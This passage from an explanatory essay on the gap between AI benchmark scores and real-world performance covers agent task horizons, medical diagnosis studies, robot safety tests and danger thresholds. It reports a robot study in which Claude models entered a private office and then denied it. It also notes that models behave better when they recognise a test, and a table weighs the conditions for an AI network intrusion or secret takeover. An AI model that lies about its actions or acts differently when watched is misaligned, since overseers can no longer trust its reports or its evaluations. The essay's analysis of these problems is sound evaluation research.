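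The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the files and permissions the agent has, or that turn out to rest on a mistake. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80 per cent success. If a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two bands were impossible, the same calculation for the remaining tasks would give an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. Impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it. They are also a normal part of work, so a company deciding how many people it can replace should take them into account.

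An agent whose time horizon is 33 times shorter is also not 33 times less capable. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI in METR's data. If the same is true in OpenAI's work, a small improvement could raise the 80 per cent horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

Naam's main point is still a good one. In the forecasts he criticises, AI does year-long tasks alone by 2027, but in the companies' records, agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. However, his figures are much better evidence about when AI could run a research programme without people than about how much damage it could do with human help.

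### Diagnoses with and without the public

Medicine has produced some of the highest benchmark scores and one of the largest gaps between scores and results in real use. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) summarises Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* the same month. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to diagnose. The system did far better, even though the physicians could use reference materials.

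In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone with symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use whatever source they normally would, such as a search engine.

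| Cases | AI alone | People |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a medical journal (Microsoft) | 83 per cent | 36 per cent (physicians without AI) |
| More typical emergency cases (Microsoft) | 80 per cent | 47 per cent (physicians without AI) |
| Naming a relevant condition (Oxford) | 94.9 per cent | Under 34.5 per cent (the public with AI) |
| Choosing the right next step (Oxford) | 56.3 per cent | Under 44.2 per cent (the public with AI) |

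People who used the models did no better than the control group. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 70 per cent of their conversations with participants, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario. Many participants had left out important details. People then lost more than half of the remaining benefit because they often failed to pick the right condition from the suggestions. A list of one serious condition and two harmless ones is useful to a doctor but may not be to a worried person at home.

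Small differences in wording also affected the models' advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in much the same way, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

In Microsoft's study, the AI controlled the conversation. In an earlier version of the benchmark, from 2025, another language model played the patient, answering the AI's questions from the case file and inventing plausible results for any test the real doctors had not ordered. A simulated patient of this kind never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. When the Oxford team replaced its participants with simulated patients, the results were better than those with real people and did not predict them well.

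The two studies are hard to compare directly because the Oxford study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The Oxford participants were also not ill. Someone who is ill could describe the pain better, but might also be too frightened to describe it calmly. The Oxford study is good evidence that untrained people may not get the information they need from a model that has it, as the laboratory trial of beginners also suggested. It does not show that a physician working with MAI-DxO would lose as much of the benefit.

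### Safe in text, unsafe with a robot

A model can also be safer in a test than in use. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in two versions of six everyday scenarios. In one version, the model controlled a simulated robot. In the other, it read about the same situation and said what it would do, and it was nearly always helpful, honest and harmless.

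The models did much worse with the robot, often because they did not understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and later denied it in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had done so.

Better vision might stop a model from handing a toddler a knife by mistake, but it would not by itself stop the model from giving a false account of something it had already identified as true or likely.

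Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so a rate of 30 per cent does not mean that household robots would hand out knives that often. The study also tested only one company's models, and only in simulation. But both versions used the same situations, so the study is strong evidence that good behaviour in a text test may not carry over to physical work, which makes text answers alone a poor basis for approving a robot.

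### What makes the gap large

The gaps between scores and real-world results in these studies have different causes, but four conditions recur: goals are unclear, mistakes have serious consequences, the model lacks information that a person on the job would have, or someone else has to review or use the result.

Models struggle with unclear goals partly because of how companies train them. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Automatic grading biases benchmarks towards the same easily checked tasks.

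Developers in METR's 2025 trial had trouble partly because much of what they knew about their projects was not in any file the AI could read. The gap between scores and real use also widens when mistakes can do serious harm. An error rate that is tolerable in a draft may be unacceptable in a prescription, so people have to check everything, and checking can take longer than doing the work themselves. Whether human involvement helps depends on the person. It reduced the models' success in the Oxford study but raised it at OpenAI, where researchers knew how to correct an agent that had gone wrong.

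Dangerous activities differ in how many of these conditions they involve.

| Activity | What keeps the gap small | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into an unmonitored network | Success is obvious, and failed attempts cost little | The attacker may not know how the network is arranged |
| Staying hidden in a defended network | The goal is clear | One mistake can expose the attacker |
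| Guiding a beginner through laboratory work | The beginner can ask again | The beginner leaves out details and may notice a failure only days later |
| Organising a secret takeover | Many copies can work on the plan | Goals change, a mistake can end the attempt, and people do much of the work |

By this reasoning, test scores should predict the danger of theft from badly defended companies fairly well but the danger of a takeover poorly. However, nobody has directly measured the gap between scores and real-world results for any of these activities, and the reasoning assumes that what holds for honest work also holds for crime.

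### When use can exceed the score

Benchmark scores usually overstate how well a model does in ordinary use, but they can also understate it. In real use, a person can help an agent that is stuck, as OpenAI's researchers often did, whereas a model in a test usually fails as soon as it goes wrong. Users may also build better tools around a model after its release, or find a use for it that its testers never considered.

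An average score over all tasks understates what a model can do for a user who is free to choose the tasks. A company that wants to automate a department needs an agent that can do nearly everything the department does, including the tasks where it succeeds only a quarter of the time. A criminal can select the crimes that suit the model, so its best results are more relevant than its average.

A test of the model alone can miss what a skilled person could achieve with it. Suppose a project has ten steps, of which an AI can do eight perfectly and two not at all. It can't finish the project by itself, so it scores zero. An expert who uses the AI for those eight steps and does the other two may finish in a fifth of the usual time.

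### What this means for danger thresholds

AI companies use test thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection, so they have to make a yes-or-no decision from an uncertain score. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and restricted research on it to more secure environments.

If real attackers would do worse than the test result implies, a company that follows the threshold will act too early, which may delay a useful product or keep a security tool from defenders. If they would do better, the company will act too late. These two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Suppose a set of precautions costs $10 million and would prevent a harm of $10 billion. The precautions are worth paying for if the chance of that harm is above 0.1 per cent. If the estimate from the test is 5 per cent and the true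 chance is 30 times lower, the true chance is about 0.17 per cent, and the company should still take the precautions. If the estimate is 1 per cent and is too high by the same factor, the true chance is about 0.03 per cent, and the precautions are not worth paying for.

If AI does much better on tests than in real use, that is a good reason to doubt a forecast that it will soon replace a profession. The gap is often a weak reason to relax a safety threshold, though, and how weak depends on how much harm is possible and how burdensome the precautions are.

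Low scores must be interpreted more carefully than high ones. A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the test was at least as easy as the real task and the testers gave the model good tools, enough time and several attempts. A company testing whether a model can help with biological weapons should also test it with experts.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that models often recognise them and behave better during them. A model could therefore stay below a threshold for misbehaviour in tests but exceed it in real use. Researchers at METR are considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy, but do not know whether these will be feasible.

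Records from real use can correct some of these errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research, because benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and may not reflect what happens inside companies. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many of its mistakes escape human review. OpenAI's task record shows that a company can collect such data, though outsiders usually see only what the company decides to publish.

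Keeping records of use suits dangers that build up gradually. If agents begin to complete week-long research tasks without help, a company that keeps these records will see the change while it can still respond. The records are much less helpful for biological attacks, because an attack might be the first clear evidence that a model can help with one. For such attacks, companies and governments have to set thresholds from tests whose relation to real harm nobody has been able to measure.
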